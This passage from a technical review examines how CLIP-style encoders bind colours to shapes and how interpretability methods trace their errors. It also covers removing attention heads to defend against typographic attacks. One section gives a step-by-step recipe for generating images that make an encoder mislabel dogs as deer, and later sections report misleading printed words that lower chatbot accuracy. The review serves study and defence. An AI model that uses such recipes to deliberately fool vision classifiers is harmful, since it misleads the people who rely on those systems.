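### Lining up the two encoders with one matrix

If the encoders store the pairing along different directions, rotating and stretching one space might bring them into line. Koishigarina and colleagues tested this with a method they call LABCLIP, short for Linear Attribute Binding CLIP. It leaves both encoders frozen and replaces the usual score v·t with

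$$v\cdot(At)$$

where A is a square matrix that starts out as the identity, so that training begins from ordinary CLIP. They trained A with CLIP's contrastive loss and added a swapped version of each caption to the batch as a wrong answer. For ViT-L/14, A has 768 by 768 entries, or about 590,000 numbers, compared with 428 million in the whole model.

With the matrix applied, the share of swapped captions that the model rejected rose from 58% to 95% on the CLEVR test scenes, from 53% to 97% on PUG:SPAR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. Its success rate at finding the right caption among all those in PUG:SPARE rose from 6% to 90%. The probe results are consistent with these gains, as the weights of the image and text probes had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.78 after the change. Every colour is equally common on every object in CLEVR and PUG:SPARE, so the matrix can't have gained from learning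 which captions sound plausible. In these tests, changing the read-out recovers information that both embeddings already contained.

On CLEVR, a matrix trained on ordinary batches also reached 95% without deliberately swapped captions. The dataset has only 192 different two-object captions, so a batch already contains many wrong captions that nearly match an image. CLIP's original training data rarely included such close alternatives.

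The results on photographs are harder to interpret. The table shows ViT-B/32, with A trained on COCO.

| Test | Original CLIP | A trained on ordinary captions | A trained with shuffled captions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 63% | 64% | 69% |
| ARO, relations | 63% | 59% | 82% |
| ARO, word order (COCO) | 48% | 32% | 81% |
| SugarCrepe, added detail | 73% | 83% | 81% |
| SugarCrepe, replaced detail | 80% | 83% | 82% |
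| SugarCrepe, swapped details | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| COCO search, right result first | 30% | 41% | 41% |

The gains on ARO depend on the shuffled captions. Koishigarina and colleagues made these by shuffling nouns and adjectives, much as ARO makes its wrong captions, so the matrix could have learned to recognise garbled text. A linear map is capable of that. If m is the average image embedding, the score splits into

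$$v\cdot(At)=m\cdot(At)+(v-m)\cdot(At)$$

and the first term is the same for every picture. Unless the image embeddings happen to average out to zero, training can use this term to penalise odd captions whatever the picture shows. That is the weakness in ARO that SugarCrepe exposed.

On SugarCrepe and COCO, most of the improvement comes without shuffled captions. Of the 12 points gained on swapped details, 7 come from ordinary training on COCO, which may just adapt the model to COCO's caption style. The other 5 or so could reflect better binding. When A was trained on CC3M, a set of three million web images, the score on swapped details was 68%. The rendered scenes are therefore much stronger evidence than the photographs that the pairing can be recovered.

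The matrix A also helps mainly with the kind of distinction it was trained on. Training it on attributes left CLIP's score at 31% on What'sUp, a dataset of photographs that differ only in where an object is. Training it on half of What'sUp raised the score on the other half to 54%.

### Coloured objects that training never showed

Koishigarina and colleagues split the scenes into training and test sets by pairs of objects. If "brown cube and red cylinder" is in the test set, no training scene shows those two together, but some show brown cubes with other objects. A probe could therefore learn eight separate detectors, one for each colour of cube, without learning a general rule for combining "brown" with "cube".

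An earlier dataset by Lewis and colleagues is stricter and keeps some coloured objects, such as brown cubes, out of training. LABCLIP scored 1.29% on it, and a fully fine-tuned CLIP had scored 0.25%. After Koishigarina and colleagues reshuffled the data so that each coloured object appeared in training, LABCLIP reached 94.3%. The dataset normally offers five captions, so guessing would score 20%. If the first two scores also came from five-caption tests, the trained models had learned to avoid the right answer, perhaps because a caption about a brown cube had never been right during training.

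Uselis and colleagues looked for the reason in the geometry of the embeddings. They averaged the embeddings of all the scenes with a red cube to get one vector for "red cube", did the same for every other object, and found that a scene is roughly the sum of its objects:

$$v_{\text{scene}}\approx u_{\text{red cube}}+u_{\text{blue sphere}}$$

For CLIP ViT-B/32 on PUG:SPARE, sums of whole-object vectors, with a separate vector for each position, explained 84% of the variation between image embeddings. Sums of separate colour and animal vectors explained 71%. The whole-object vectors thus contain information specific to each colour-animal pairing, which a sum needs in order to preserve binding. Subtracting the colour and animal vectors from each scene's embedding reduced the accuracy of a probe for single colours and animals from 94% to 5%, but reduced that of a probe for whole objects only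 from 96% to 85%.

The linear probes work because a probe for red cubes only has to detect one vector in a sum of two. This sum also makes it possible to edit a scene's embedding by subtracting the vector for "red cube" and adding the one for "green cube". On CLEVR, the edited vector landed nearest to the intended scene almost every time when the two objects differed in both colour and shape, but only 38% of the time when they shared a colour or a shape.

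They then asked whether the vector for an unfamiliar object can be predicted from its colour and shape. They trained small networks to predict a scene's embedding from labels such as "red" and "cube", and tested them on scenes made entirely of held-out objects. Probes could read the individual colours and shapes from the predicted image embeddings 97% of the time, but could read the whole objects at most 17% of the time, or 21% for text embeddings. CLIP seems to store each coloured object more or less as a separate item. If both encoders do this independently, there is no reason to expect their vectors for an unfamiliar object to line up, and a matrix fitted to familiar objects won't align them.

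The evidence for this is limited because the small networks had few examples from which to learn a rule. CLEVR has only 24 coloured shapes, and PUG:SPARE has 96 coloured animals. Uselis and colleagues compare CLIP with paired encoders that they trained from scratch on symbolic scenes. Those encoders did handle unseen objects, in some cases almost perfectly, but their scenes drew on between 400 and 125,000 possible objects. With 400, the encoders had to be trained on about half of the objects before binding carried over to the rest, and with 2,500 or more they needed about 30%. CLIP might look more regular in a test with a larger vocabulary. The experiment does show that encoders that give each scene a single vector can learn a general rule.

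Miranda and colleagues found no improvement on swapped scenes when they trained a small transformer on whole-image and whole-caption embeddings. LABCLIP may have succeeded where this failed because it was trained on the same few colours and shapes that appeared in its tests. Without that overlap, a read-out has to rely on a general rule, which CLIP may not have.

### From two rendered objects to photographs

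Two solids on a plain background are an easy case. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured binding in much busier scenes and argue that linear probes are the wrong tool for it. They count information in bits. Suppose someone already knows which colours and shapes occur in a picture. There is still some uncertainty about which coloured shapes are present, and they define the binding score as the share of that uncertainty which the representation removes:

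$$\beta^*=1-\frac{H(O\mid Z,F)}{H(O\mid F)}$$

Here O is the list of objects present, F is the list of features present, Z is the representation, and H measures uncertainty. Since F is given, a representation that only lists colours and shapes scores zero, which avoids the problem with the 12% baseline.

Their most detailed results are for DINOv2, in pictures with 18 coloured shapes each. A linear probe on the class token, the single vector that summarises the image, recovered 0.8% of the information about which colour went with which shape. A quadratic probe, which can multiply a signal for "red" by a signal for "square", recovered 37.9%, and a deep network recovered 42.4%. A probe with access to all the patch tokens recovered 94.1%. The near-perfect results of linear probes on two-object scenes probably don't carry over to crowded ones, because two object vectors are easy to tell apart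 in a sum, but 18 interfere with one another.

For CLIP, Huang and colleagues joined the class token to the average of the patch tokens, which gives the probe somewhat more information than the embedding that CLIP compares with captions. ViT-L/14 scored 68.1% on CLEVR and 47.7% on flat coloured shapes. On two selections from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs annotated in detail, it scored 45.8% for colours and 39.9% for the most common attributes. A version that takes higher-resolution images scored 46.4% and 45.6%. Photographs therefore seem about as hard as the busier synthetic scenes, and CLIP keeps a little under half of the pairings.

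The figures for photographs are less certain than those for synthetic scenes, because Huang and colleagues could calculate the starting uncertainty exactly for scenes they generated but had to approximate it for Visual Genome. If the approximation ignores that bananas are usually yellow, a probe can score well on binding just by recognising a banana, which would make CLIP's scores on photographs too high.

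Uselis and colleagues ran their own test on 625 AI-generated pictures, each showing two objects with printed patterns, such as a striped mug beside a floral vase. Summing the two objects' vectors identified the right picture among all 625 in 54% of cases. When the only alternatives were the same picture with its patterns swapped and two random pictures, it did so 81% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Summing object vectors therefore still works outside plain renderings, though less well. However, generated studio shots are tidier than real photographs.

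### When a new read-out is enough

Changing the read-out can repair errors on pairings that both embeddings contain. Training LABCLIP on CLEVR was also more than a hundred times faster than fine-tuning the whole model on the same task. A photo library with millions of stored image embeddings can keep them all, since only the text query passes through LABCLIP's matrix. The repair works under fairly narrow conditions, with few objects per picture and only combinations that were in the matrix's training data. In a crowded scene, much of the pairing information may be missing from the stored vector, and no matrix can recover it.

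The matrix also lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, from 56% to 46% when trained on COCO and to 51% when trained on CC3M. It changes every zero-shot classifier, including those for pictures of a single object, where there is nothing to bind. Since the encoders stay the same, a search tool could avoid most of this loss by applying the matrix only to queries that describe several objects.

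## What inspection of neurons and learned features reveals

A probe can detect a colour pairing in an embedding, but it can't show which part of the network links two concepts. To find that part, researchers examine either single neurons in the image encoder or the features that a sparse autoencoder learns from the encoder's output. A neuron that responds to both ships and cars, for example, should help predict which pictures the encoder will get wrong.

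### How a neuron reaches the embedding

What the MLP neurons add directly to the embedding is nearly the same for every picture. Switching a neuron off isn't very informative either, because other neurons often carry the same concept and later layers can make up for the loss. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore developed a "second-order lens", which follows a neuron's output through the later attention heads to the embedding. For neuron n and picture I, the effect is

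$$\phi_n(I)=\sum_{h}\sum_{i} p_i(I)\,a_{h,i}(I)\;P\,W_h\,w_n$$

Here p_i is how strongly the neuron fires on token i, and w_n is the fixed vector it adds to the token. The weight a_{h,i} is how much head h counts that token when it updates the class token, and W_h is the head's matrix. P is the final projection, and h runs over the heads in later layers. Only p_i and a_{h,i} depend on the picture.

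In a 12-layer ViT-B/32, replacing these effects with their averages for every neuron in layer 9 reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. Replacing the neurons' activations instead, and letting the later layers respond, gave an accuracy of 52.3%. The lens therefore measures what a neuron contributes to the embedding, which can be more than the network would lose without it. Layers 8 to 10 mattered most. In a ViT-L/14, the effects were weaker and spread over more layers.

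They approximated each neuron's effect by a single direction:

$$\phi_n(I)\approx x_n(I)\,r_n+b_n$$

The direction r_n is fixed, the strength x_n depends on the image, and b_n is the neuron's average effect. In layer 9, one direction explained only 48.2% of the variation in the effects, but replacing the real effects with this approximation barely changed ImageNet accuracy. The rest of the variation seems to matter little for classification.

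Gandelsman and colleagues described r_n in words with an algorithm that picks a few of the 30,000 most common English words so that a weighted sum of their embeddings approximates r_n. The top words for one neuron were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the pictures with the largest effects showed cars and boats.

Some words in these lists are not meaningful. It took 128 words or phrases per neuron to get close to the original accuracy, and a sum of that many can fit a direction even if some only correct errors left by the others. For example, one neuron's top words were "runners" and "races", but also "expiration" and, with a negative weight, "dolphin". Checking whether the descriptions predict the encoder's mistakes would be a better test of them.

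### Predicting mistakes from shared neurons

When the encoder has to choose between "dog" and "deer", a neuron changes the lead of "deer" by about

$$x_n(I)\;r_n\cdot(t_{\text{deer}}-t_{\text{dog}})$$

If the dot product is positive, anything that activates the neuron favours "deer", even if it has nothing to do with deer. Gandelsman and colleagues used this to produce pictures of dogs that the encoder would mistake for deer:

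1. Take the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 with the largest dot products, positive or negative.
2. Score each word by its weight in those neurons' descriptions, multiplied by the neuron's dot product, and keep the top 25.
3. Ask a language model for picture descriptions that mention a dog and as many of these words as possible, but no deer.
4. Generate 100 images from ten of the descriptions.
5. Remove by hand any image that shows a deer or doesn't show a dog.

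The experiment covered five pairs of classes, with three runs for each pair. The table gives the average number of images out of 100 that got the wrong label. For comparison, the experiment also used words from 100 random neurons, and words whose embeddings were most similar to the difference between the two labels' embeddings.

| Pictured object and wrong label | Words from the selected neurons | Words from random neurons | Words similar to the label difference |
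|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, labelled deer | 22.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Bird, labelled frog | 8.0 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| Ship, labelled automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship, labelled truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse, labelled automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The images for the random control neurons are also crowded with unrelated objects, so crowding alone can't explain the errors. Looking inside the network also worked better than using text embeddings alone, although the difference for birds and frogs was within the variation between runs.

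The effect is small outside dogs and deer, where at most 8 of every 100 images fooled the classifier. The test covers only five pairs and one small encoder. It also relies on people to remove unsuitable images, since a generated picture that really contained a deer would otherwise count as a success, and a few borderline decisions could noticeably change a score of five or six. The lens also leaves out how neurons affect each other and where later heads attend. The experiment therefore shows that shared neurons help predict confusions, but not that they account for most of them.

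### Tracing a score to learned features

Gandelsman and colleagues chose the pairs of labels in advance. In *From What to How*, Dreyer and colleagues searched more broadly for confusions, using features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. They trained autoencoders with 30,000 features on the class token after the last layer of several encoders, and represented each image with only its 64 strongest features.

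To measure how much feature k contributes to a picture's cosine similarity y with a caption, they estimated how far y would fall if the feature's activation f_k were zero:

$$R_k=y-y\big|_{f_k=0}\;\approx\; f_k\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial f_k}$$

This is activation times gradient. The gradient says how fast the score changes as the feature gets stronger, so one calculation covers all the features at once. A simpler method, the logit lens, only compares the feature's direction with the caption. To see the difference, let c_t be the feature's cosine similarity with the caption and c_v its cosine similarity with the picture's embedding, both after the final projection. If one ignores a small offset in the encoder's last normalisation step, R_k is a positive multiple of

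$$f_k\,(c_t-y\,c_v)$$

The second term arises because cosine similarity ignores length. Suppose a picture scores 0.25 for a caption, and a feature has a cosine of 0.10 with the caption and 0.50 with the picture. The bracket is then 0.10 − 0.25 × 0.50 = −0.025, so the feature lowers the picture's score for the caption even though the feature itself matches the caption slightly.

Dreyer and colleagues checked activation times gradient by switching features off, or back on, in order of their estimated contribution. It predicted the changes in score much better than a random order did, and better than the logit lens, which ignores how strongly a feature fires. Like the background analysis by Agarwal and colleagues, it explains the score for one label, not how far that label outscores the correct one.

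### A catalogue of failures

Dreyer and colleagues used these contributions to look for mistakes in CLIP ViT-B/16:

1. For each ImageNet class, measure what every feature contributes to the score for the class name on about 200 pictures of that class. Record the mean μ and standard deviation σ.
2. Find pictures of other things that score about as high for the same name.
3. For each feature on those pictures, calculate z = (R − μ)/σ, and flag the feature if z is above 3.
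4. Look at the pictures that activate the flagged features and decide what went wrong.

A flagged feature contributes far more to the score than it does on real members of the class. The threshold assumes contributions roughly follow a bell curve. This is doubtful for SAE features, most of which are zero on most pictures, so the threshold is better understood as a way to pick cases for people to check.

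The search produced more than 220 cases of four kinds. The last column shows how much a fuller class name and prompt templates helped the encoder separate real members of the class from the misleading pictures. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random real member scores higher than a random misleading picture.

| Kind of failure | Cases | Change in AUROC with better prompts |
|---|---|---|
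| Ambiguous words, such as "crane" | 76 | +0.151 |
| Compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 | +0.055 |
| Written text in the picture | 21 | +0.117 |
| Spurious visual cues | 57 | −0.005 |

Two thirds of the cases come from ambiguous words and compound nouns. The text embedding of "crane" lies close to both the bird and the machine, though the image encoder may represent the two separately. A fuller name helps because it changes the text embedding. Better prompts did not help with spurious visual cues. These cues probably raise the concept's score however the user describes it.

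The counts depend on ImageNet's class names, which include many ambiguous or compound names for animals and objects, so they don't measure how common each failure is. The 57 visual cues may also include some or all of the 50 that Dreyer and colleagues took from earlier work, in which case the search itself found few new ones.

Text prompts resisted spurious visual cues better than linear classifiers trained on the image embeddings, but did worse on ambiguous names and written text. This is partly because a classifier trained on pictures of cranes, the birds, never uses the ambiguous word "crane", but can learn any background that often appears with the birds in its training set.

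The test's design probably exaggerates both differences. The ambiguous names and written words come from mistakes made with text prompts, while many of the spurious cues come from earlier work on ImageNet, the classifiers' training dataset. Larger encoders did better overall, but some of that improvement may also be due to selection, since the search looked for mistakes made by the smaller ViT-B/16.

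### Red skin and melanoma

Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate melanoma from other skin lesions, using embeddings from WhyLesion-CLIP, a CLIP-style model for skin images. Two of the SAE features that contributed most to the answer "not melanoma" responded to red or pink backgrounds, a spurious cue for the diagnosis.

To test whether the classifier relied on this cue, the researchers doubled the red channel of the test images. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The average of the two fell by only about three points. Reddening an image therefore mostly pushed the classifier towards "not melanoma", and missing a melanoma is the more dangerous mistake for a patient. This evidence is stronger than a correlation because the researchers changed the cue directly. However, they reddened the lesion as well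 as the surrounding skin, and redness in the lesion can be a real sign of melanoma.

They then retrained the classifier on altered embeddings:

$$v'=v+\alpha\,(p-\tfrac12)\,u$$

Here u points from images with little red to images with a lot of it, p is a random number between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength. Redness now varied at random during training, which made it a less useful clue. Reddening the images lowered the new classifier's melanoma accuracy by 5.1 points instead of 20.6.

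The encoder didn't change, so its embeddings still contain the red feature, and only the classifier's use of it is different. The repair worked on images with altered pixels, although training had altered only the embeddings. Both alterations involved redness, so the experiment doesn't show whether the classifier relies less on other shortcuts.

### Whether mixed units cause binding errors

In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) attribute CLIP's binding errors to superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. They first made heat maps of the image regions that raise the score for a caption. For a picture of a red square and a green circle, the caption "a green square" highlighted both shapes. This is weak evidence of a binding failure, because each shape matches half of the caption and neither matches all of it.

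They then recorded 24,576 units in CLIP ViT-L/14 on 500 synthetic images that varied across five shapes, six colours and five positions. For each unit, they counted how often each of these 16 features appeared in the 30 images that activated it most. One unit in layer 16 responded to circles, squares and the colour pink.

To connect such units with errors, they gave every pair of features f and g a superposition score, using the 1,000 most selective units:

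$$S(f,g)=\sum_n\left(a_{n,f}+a_{n,g}\right)$$

where a_{n,f} is feature f's share of the counts for unit n, so the 16 shares add up to one. Pairs with higher scores tended to have average embeddings that were closer together, and the encoder's embeddings of them were easier to mix up.

However, the score can't show that two features share units. If one unit responds only to red and another only to squares, S for red and square is 2. S is also 2 if both units respond half to red and half to squares. A high score shows only that many selective units respond to one feature or the other.

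The error measure also doesn't test whether the encoder represents which colour belongs to which shape, because it counts how often an embedding lies closest to the average for the wrong feature. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues call the correlation weak and leave establishing a direct causal link to future work. They didn't switch off or change any units, so the experiment gives no causal evidence that superposition produces binding errors. Linear probes succeed on two-object scenes, so any mixing doesn't destroy the pairing of colour and shape in easy cases.

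The units that Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues recorded are outputs of each MLP's last linear layer, not neurons in the usual sense. Each output is a weighted sum of all the hidden neurons in that MLP, so it could respond to several concepts even if every hidden neuron responded to only one.

### The dispute over mixed neurons

Many researchers used to think that most hidden neurons were mixed as well. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit of study because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. It gave the example of a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

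In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata found that the neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with a better architecture but the same size and data. At least 99% of the neurons in the new version's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original's.

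For language models, the main estimate comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata thinks most of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that start by detecting one concept and expand to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

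Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to a language model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for two inputs with little in common, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, but its output for both was the name John.

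In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to the essay, report that neurons are sparse and easy to describe. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) replies that the companion paper measured sparsity in only one model, and reports that across 23 language models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This shows that many neurons work together on each token, but not that any one of them is mixed. The 90% estimate is also still untested by inneratom-ai.

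None of these figures come from a CLIP-style encoder. The language models' neurons also differ in design from those in the encoder that Gandelsman and colleagues studied. They can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so Cammarata counts the two signs separately, while the encoder's neurons hardly go below zero. Auditing CLIP's hidden neurons with the same methods would be more informative than assuming the 90% figure applies to them.

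Some CLIP neurons that seem to combine unrelated concepts may each represent a single concept. One neuron's top words, "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", could all describe expensive vehicles. Another neuron's top words, "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", fit winter.

If a yacht activates a neuron that raises the score for "cabriolet", it misleads the classifier whether or not the two concepts share that neuron for a good reason. Cammarata reports that smaller versions of InceptionV1 have one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions have several. Neurons that group similar things this way could easily contribute to confusion between look-alikes, such as a hose and a snake.

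*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests how both sides could be partly right. Linsefors expects superposition in the vectors that carry information between layers, but not in the hidden neurons. The outputs that Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues recorded go straight into those vectors, so they could mix concepts even if the hidden neurons do not. Even then, the final embedding has too few dimensions to avoid all overlap between concepts.

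### How reliable the labels are

Most of this work depends on labels that a program assigns to neurons or features. Dreyer and colleagues label an SAE feature by averaging the embeddings of the images that activate it most and finding the class name closest to that average. The embeddings come from MobileCLIP, another CLIP-style encoder, which may confuse the same concepts. For example, a feature that responds only to the printed word "apple" could get the same label as one that responds to the fruit, which would hide the distinction a researcher is looking for. This problem is less likely to affect the catalogue of failures, because people looked at the images.

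SAE dictionaries vary between training runs, so a second run might produce a different catalogue of features. For ViT-L/14, Dreyer and colleagues studied only the 17,455 of 30,000 features that were active often enough. Most of these responded to pictures with no obvious common theme, though features that activated strongly were usually easier to interpret.

Describing an embedding in words can leave out concepts that the image shows. In *ConceptBasis*, Zhou and Gerych (2026) tested SpLiCE, which rewrites a CLIP embedding as a sum of a few word embeddings. For pictures that showed a given concept, the word for that concept had a weight of zero 92.7% of the time. For example, a picture of a tiger may be described by "tiger" alone, with zero weight on "animal". Gandelsman and colleagues use a similar technique to describe neurons, so a word missing from a description doesn't show that the neuron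 is unrelated to that concept.

Two concepts can also look more entangled than they are if they often appear in the same pictures. Zhou and Gerych measured the overlap between the directions of 256 concepts, using a small network trained on top of a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder. When they calculated each direction by comparing pictures with and without the concept, the typical cosine was 0.171. When they accounted for all the other labelled concepts at the same time, it fell to 0.111, although the embeddings were the same. Random directions in a space of that size would have a typical cosine of about 0.063, so some real overlap probably remains.

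## What happens when components are removed without retraining

A neuron or attention head can respond to two concepts and still play little part in the encoder's mistakes. Researchers test this by switching the component off and running the encoder again. If the encoder stops confusing the two concepts and little else changes, that component was responsible for the confusion. This is causal evidence because the two runs differ only in that component.

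Removing a head removes its direct contribution to the embedding and also changes the input to later layers, which can enlarge or undo the effect. A convincing experiment needs to test the model on ordinary images, to show what else the component was doing, and compare the result with removing the same number of random components, to show whether any damage of that size would have helped.

Removing a component is a good repair only if that component handles the unwanted cue and nothing else. Switching off the neuron that responds to both ships and cars would stop ships from raising the score for "car", but it would also remove some of the evidence used to recognise real cars. Removal is promising for written text because some attention heads in CLIP seem to specialise in it.

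### Heads that read

*Dyslexify* starts by locating where written text enters the network. The researchers printed a wrong class name on each picture in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At every layer of several OpenCLIP encoders, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to name the object and one to name the printed word. The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did badly in the first half of the network, then improved sharply, and was more than 99% accurate at the last layer. Accuracy mostly rose after attention steps and fell after MLPs, so the researchers focused on attention heads in their search for the source.

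The probes show that the class token contains the word, but not that the encoder's answers depend on it. To test that, the researchers chose heads to remove:

1. Add text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs, and measure what share of each head's attention to the patches falls on the text.
2. Rank the heads by this share and go down the list, removing one at a time.
3. Keep a head switched off only if this improves accuracy on pictures with misleading words.
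4. Stop when accuracy on ordinary pictures has fallen by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row that bring no improvement.

A head that is switched off here adds nothing to the class token but still updates the patch tokens. The search switched off 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B and between 24 and 29 in each of four larger encoders.

Accuracy on the pictures with printed words rose by 16.7 to 22.1 points. On ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures, it rose by 0.6 points for ViT-B and fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points for the other models. These losses are small partly because the search stops before accuracy falls much. Datasets that were not used in the search are a better guide, and the largest loss on those was 1.7 points, on types of aircraft.

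The improvement also extended to handwriting, although the search used only printed words. On the 180 photographs by Materzyńska and colleagues, the five encoders gained 9 to 31 points. In WhyLesion-CLIP, the skin-image model, misleading text lowered accuracy on a melanoma test from 84.1% to 62.1%. Removing heads chosen on a different set of skin images raised it to 81.4%, and accuracy without text was 84.4% after the removal.

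In a further experiment, the researchers adjusted the selected heads instead of switching them off. In each of these heads, the class token divides its attention between itself and the image patches. The more attention the researchers shifted to the class token, the less often the model labeled an image with the word printed on it. Shifting attention back to the patches made the attack stronger. This graded response is hard to explain as a side effect of general damage to the model.

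### Finding the heads without labels

*Dyslexify* ranks attention heads by where they attend in the image. But a head can attend to a patch containing text and pass on other information, such as the colour of the sign. The method's search also requires labelled images and must measure accuracy again for every head it tries.

Two methods from the University of Virginia try to avoid both problems. The first, from July 2026, is *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*. It takes a direction u in a head's output space and measures how much each patch contributes along it. Let a_j be the head's attention to patch j, v_j the content it takes from that patch, and o the head's output, which is the attention-weighted sum of the v_j. If the attention score of patch j before normalisation is s_j, then

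$$\frac{\partial (o\cdot u)}{\partial s_j}=a_j\,(v_j-o)\cdot u$$

A patch's value is close to zero unless the head attends to it and its content differs from the head's average output. The method keeps the positive values and averages them separately over text patches (T) and all other patches (R). The head's score is T/(T + R), averaged over many directions and images.

The directions u are random. The paper describes this as a lottery in which some directions happen to match a concept, but there is a simpler reason why it could work. Averaged over random directions, the positive part of the expression above is proportional to

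$$a_j\,\lVert v_j-o\rVert$$

so the score roughly measures attention times distinctiveness, and no direction needs to match the concept of text. The method needs only 1,280 unlabelled images with text added at a known place, and finds the heads in under a minute.

The second method, which Liu and colleagues published in November, trains a separate sparse dictionary for each head and scores the head's features in two ways. One score is the text attribution above, with learned features in place of random directions. The other, called clarity, is the average cosine similarity between the images that activate a feature most. A feature for ducks activates on pictures that look alike, while a feature for text activates on book covers, watermarks and shop signs, which have little else in common. Low clarity therefore suggests a reading head, and measuring it requires no added text.

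The table gives averages over five OpenCLIP encoders, from ViT-B/16 to the much larger ViT-bigG/14. RTA-100 contains 1,000 images with misleading words. The last column uses ImageNet-100 pictures to which an image-editing model added words in forms such as neon signs, billboards and watermarks.

| How the heads were chosen | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Added signs and watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
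| No removal | 81.5% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| *Dyslexify*, rerun by Liu and colleagues | 81.3% | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Text attribution, random directions (July) | 81.0% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| Text attribution, learned features (November) | 81.1% | 70.8% | 76.7% |
| Clarity (November) | 80.5% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| Clarity, heads removed only when unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 74.8% |

The original *Dyslexify* results, which used much more data, average 68.5% on RTA-100. The newer methods still do better, but the trained dictionaries do not clearly outperform random directions. Since such different ways of choosing heads give similar results, the finding that a few late heads carry most of the information about text in an image looks fairly solid. In ViT-H/14, removing four heads raised RTA-100 accuracy from 53.4% to 66.5%. Removing 15 raised it to 76.3%, and removing 24 brought no further improvement.

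The last row of the table uses a gate. For each selected head, Liu and colleagues measured how much it usually adds to the class token on pictures without text, and recorded the mean μ and standard deviation σ. The head is then switched off only for pictures where its contribution φ is unusually large:

$$\frac{\varphi-\mu}{\sigma}>\theta$$

For ViT-bigG/14, where removing the low-clarity heads cost 3.3 points on ordinary pictures, the gate reduced the cost to 0.4.

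The November paper also has the most thorough control. For each encoder, Liu and colleagues removed 20 random sets of late heads, each as large as the set chosen by clarity. The average change in accuracy on pictures with words ranged from −5.1 to +7.9 points across encoders. Some sets did much better, presumably because they happened to include reading heads. For ViT-bigG/14, the best random set gained 12.6 points, almost as much as the chosen set's 12.8. But random removal lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 3.9 to 11.6 points on average. Accuracy on ordinary pictures is therefore an important part of the evidence, since a gain on pictures with words could sometimes come from luck.

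### What the removed heads respond to

Liu and colleagues repeated the text attribution test with scrambled letter shapes in place of real words. The ranking of heads was almost identical in ViT-B/16 (rank correlation 0.98) and similar in ViT-H/14 (0.79). The selected heads therefore seem to respond to the look of writing, even when it doesn't spell anything. In ViT-B/16, even a blank border gave a ranking that predicted fairly well which heads mattered, so some of that encoder's "reading" heads may respond to picture borders in general.

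The heads carry information about written words into the class token, so removing them keeps most of that information out. But removal doesn't separate the written word "taxi" from an actual taxi in the embedding space. Any information about the word that reaches the class token another way can still raise the score for taxis.

The confusion between words and things also affected the clarity score. When Liu and colleagues computed the score on pictures that each carried one of five words, it no longer predicted which heads mattered in ViT-H/14. They had measured the similarity between pictures with CLIP, which places pictures with the same written word close together, so a text feature seems to have a clear visual theme. When they measured similarity in the same sets of pictures with the image-only DINOv2, the score again predicted which heads mattered.

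### Little effect inside chatbots

*Dyslexify* protects only the class token, so it may not protect chatbots that use the patch tokens. In SCAM, the more robust encoder similarly lost its advantage inside LLaVA.

Both 2026 methods therefore switch off the selected heads for every token in chatbot tests, which use RIO-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading words. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, seven chatbots from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families each gained between 0.0 and 1.7 points, averaged over three levels of difficulty. These gains are small compared with the accuracy lost to misleading words. In the November tests, Gemma 3 12B, which uses a SigLIP encoder, answered 94.6% of questions correctly without misleading words and 49.9% on the easiest set with them. Removing heads raised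 the second figure to 52.3%.

It isn't clear that even this gain comes from removing the right heads. In a separate run on the same model, Liu and colleagues compared their selection with one random set of the same size from the same layers:

| Questions | No removal | Selected heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No misleading words | 94.8% | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| Easy | 50.7% | 51.7% | 51.8% |
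| Medium | 48.6% | 49.7% | 49.6% |
| Hard | 46.7% | 46.9% | 46.0% |

The selected heads give better results than the random ones only on the hard questions, and a comparison with one random set is weak evidence. Liu and colleagues therefore don't claim that their choice of heads is better than a random one in chatbots.

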